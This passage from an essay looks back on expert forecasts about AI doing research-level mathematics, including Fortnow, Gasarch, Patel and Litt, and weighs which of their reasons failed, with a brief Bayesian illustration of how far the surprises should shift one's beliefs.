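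A second result concerned the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant, *ad* − *bc*, differs only in a sign and can be computed quickly even for large grids. Anthropic proved that no comparably fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this does not bring P versus NP within reach. Ordinary computer programs can do much more than add and multiply, and the proof provides no way to show that programs using those other operations would also be slow.

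Fortnow is right about that gap, but other details in the same post weaken his case. Specialists had developed an elaborate programme based on algebraic geometry to tackle the permanent. Anthropic's proof used almost none of it and relied partly on diagonalization, a technique that Fortnow had surveyed in 2000. Experts can therefore overestimate how much new theory a problem needs. A reader of the December post objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, so anyone making a confident prediction about AI must also be confident about what people could do in centuries.

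Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch has a longer record of predictions about one problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. He expected a proof by 2011 when asked in 2006, and by 2026 when asked in 2016 (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but an AI system proved it within the year.

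### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) makes two predictions whose dates have not yet arrived: AI will be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

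Mathematics was a major reason for the change. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so many subjects did not connect them to make discoveries. By autumn 2026, models were making hundreds of such discoveries in mathematics. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields, but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without this ability. Patel thinks AI research needs the ability less than mathematics does, because a company cares mainly about whether a new training method works.

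The new forecast is compatible with what Patel wrote in June about how much data models need. A system can learn very inefficiently and still improve fast if its developers keep supplying more data and compute.

### Which reasons failed

The forecasters' argument from the length of research projects proved most clearly wrong. Litt told Epoch AI that no model could do a task that takes a person six months, and he expected high-quality mathematics to follow once models could do software projects of that size. Models began to solve major open problems when the software tasks they could reliably finish were only hours long.

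One explanation is that a model doesn't have to spend its time as a person would. Litt noted that a mathematician may need a long time to discover a fact that a model has already learned from the literature. Developers can also run many copies at once. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do at most 880,000 hours of work, about a century of continuous work by one agent. But long projects may still be difficult without a human guide, since Alpöge directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis for months.

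The companies have not published enough about their training data to settle whether scarce data was ever a real obstacle. In the interview, Litt described models as weak in algebraic geometry and number theory, and suggested that they did better in optimization partly because experts at OpenAI had produced a lot of training data for it. Later results in number theory show that the weakness was temporary. If developers overcame it by commissioning or generating more data, Litt was right about the cause and wrong only about how long it would last. If the models instead learned to do more with the same papers, the scarcity mattered less than he thought.

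The lack of records of how mathematicians think did not stop the models either. Fortnow was wrong about the pace, but his guess that machines might learn through repeated failure was fairly good, since practising on problems and having the attempts checked is a rough version of that.

The forecasters who stressed how easily mathematics can be checked did better than those who stressed what was missing from the text. Even so, Hilton's predicted dates look too late, so ease of checking alone may not explain the speed of progress.

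### Forecasts about unrestricted systems

None of these forecasters predicted what a model could do with a bounded corpus. Systems with unrestricted data could advance quickly whether or not the published literature alone is enough to learn research-level mathematics.

Suppose someone starts out undecided, giving a 50% chance that the literature is enough. If it is, fast progress by unrestricted systems might be somewhat more likely, say 60% instead of 40%, because developers would have more than they needed. After seeing fast progress, the person should raise the estimate to

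(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%

The 60% and 40% are only illustrative, but any two similar numbers would also lead to a small change. The person also shouldn't repeat the calculation for every failed forecast. The bet, the FrontierMath scores and the Millennium problems all depended on the same few companies and many of the same improvements in their models, so they are closer to one surprise than to several.

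Byrnes's prediction of a brain-like algorithm that needs far less training is more relevant to learning from a limited corpus. The success of language models trained on enormous amounts of data doesn't show whether such an algorithm exists.
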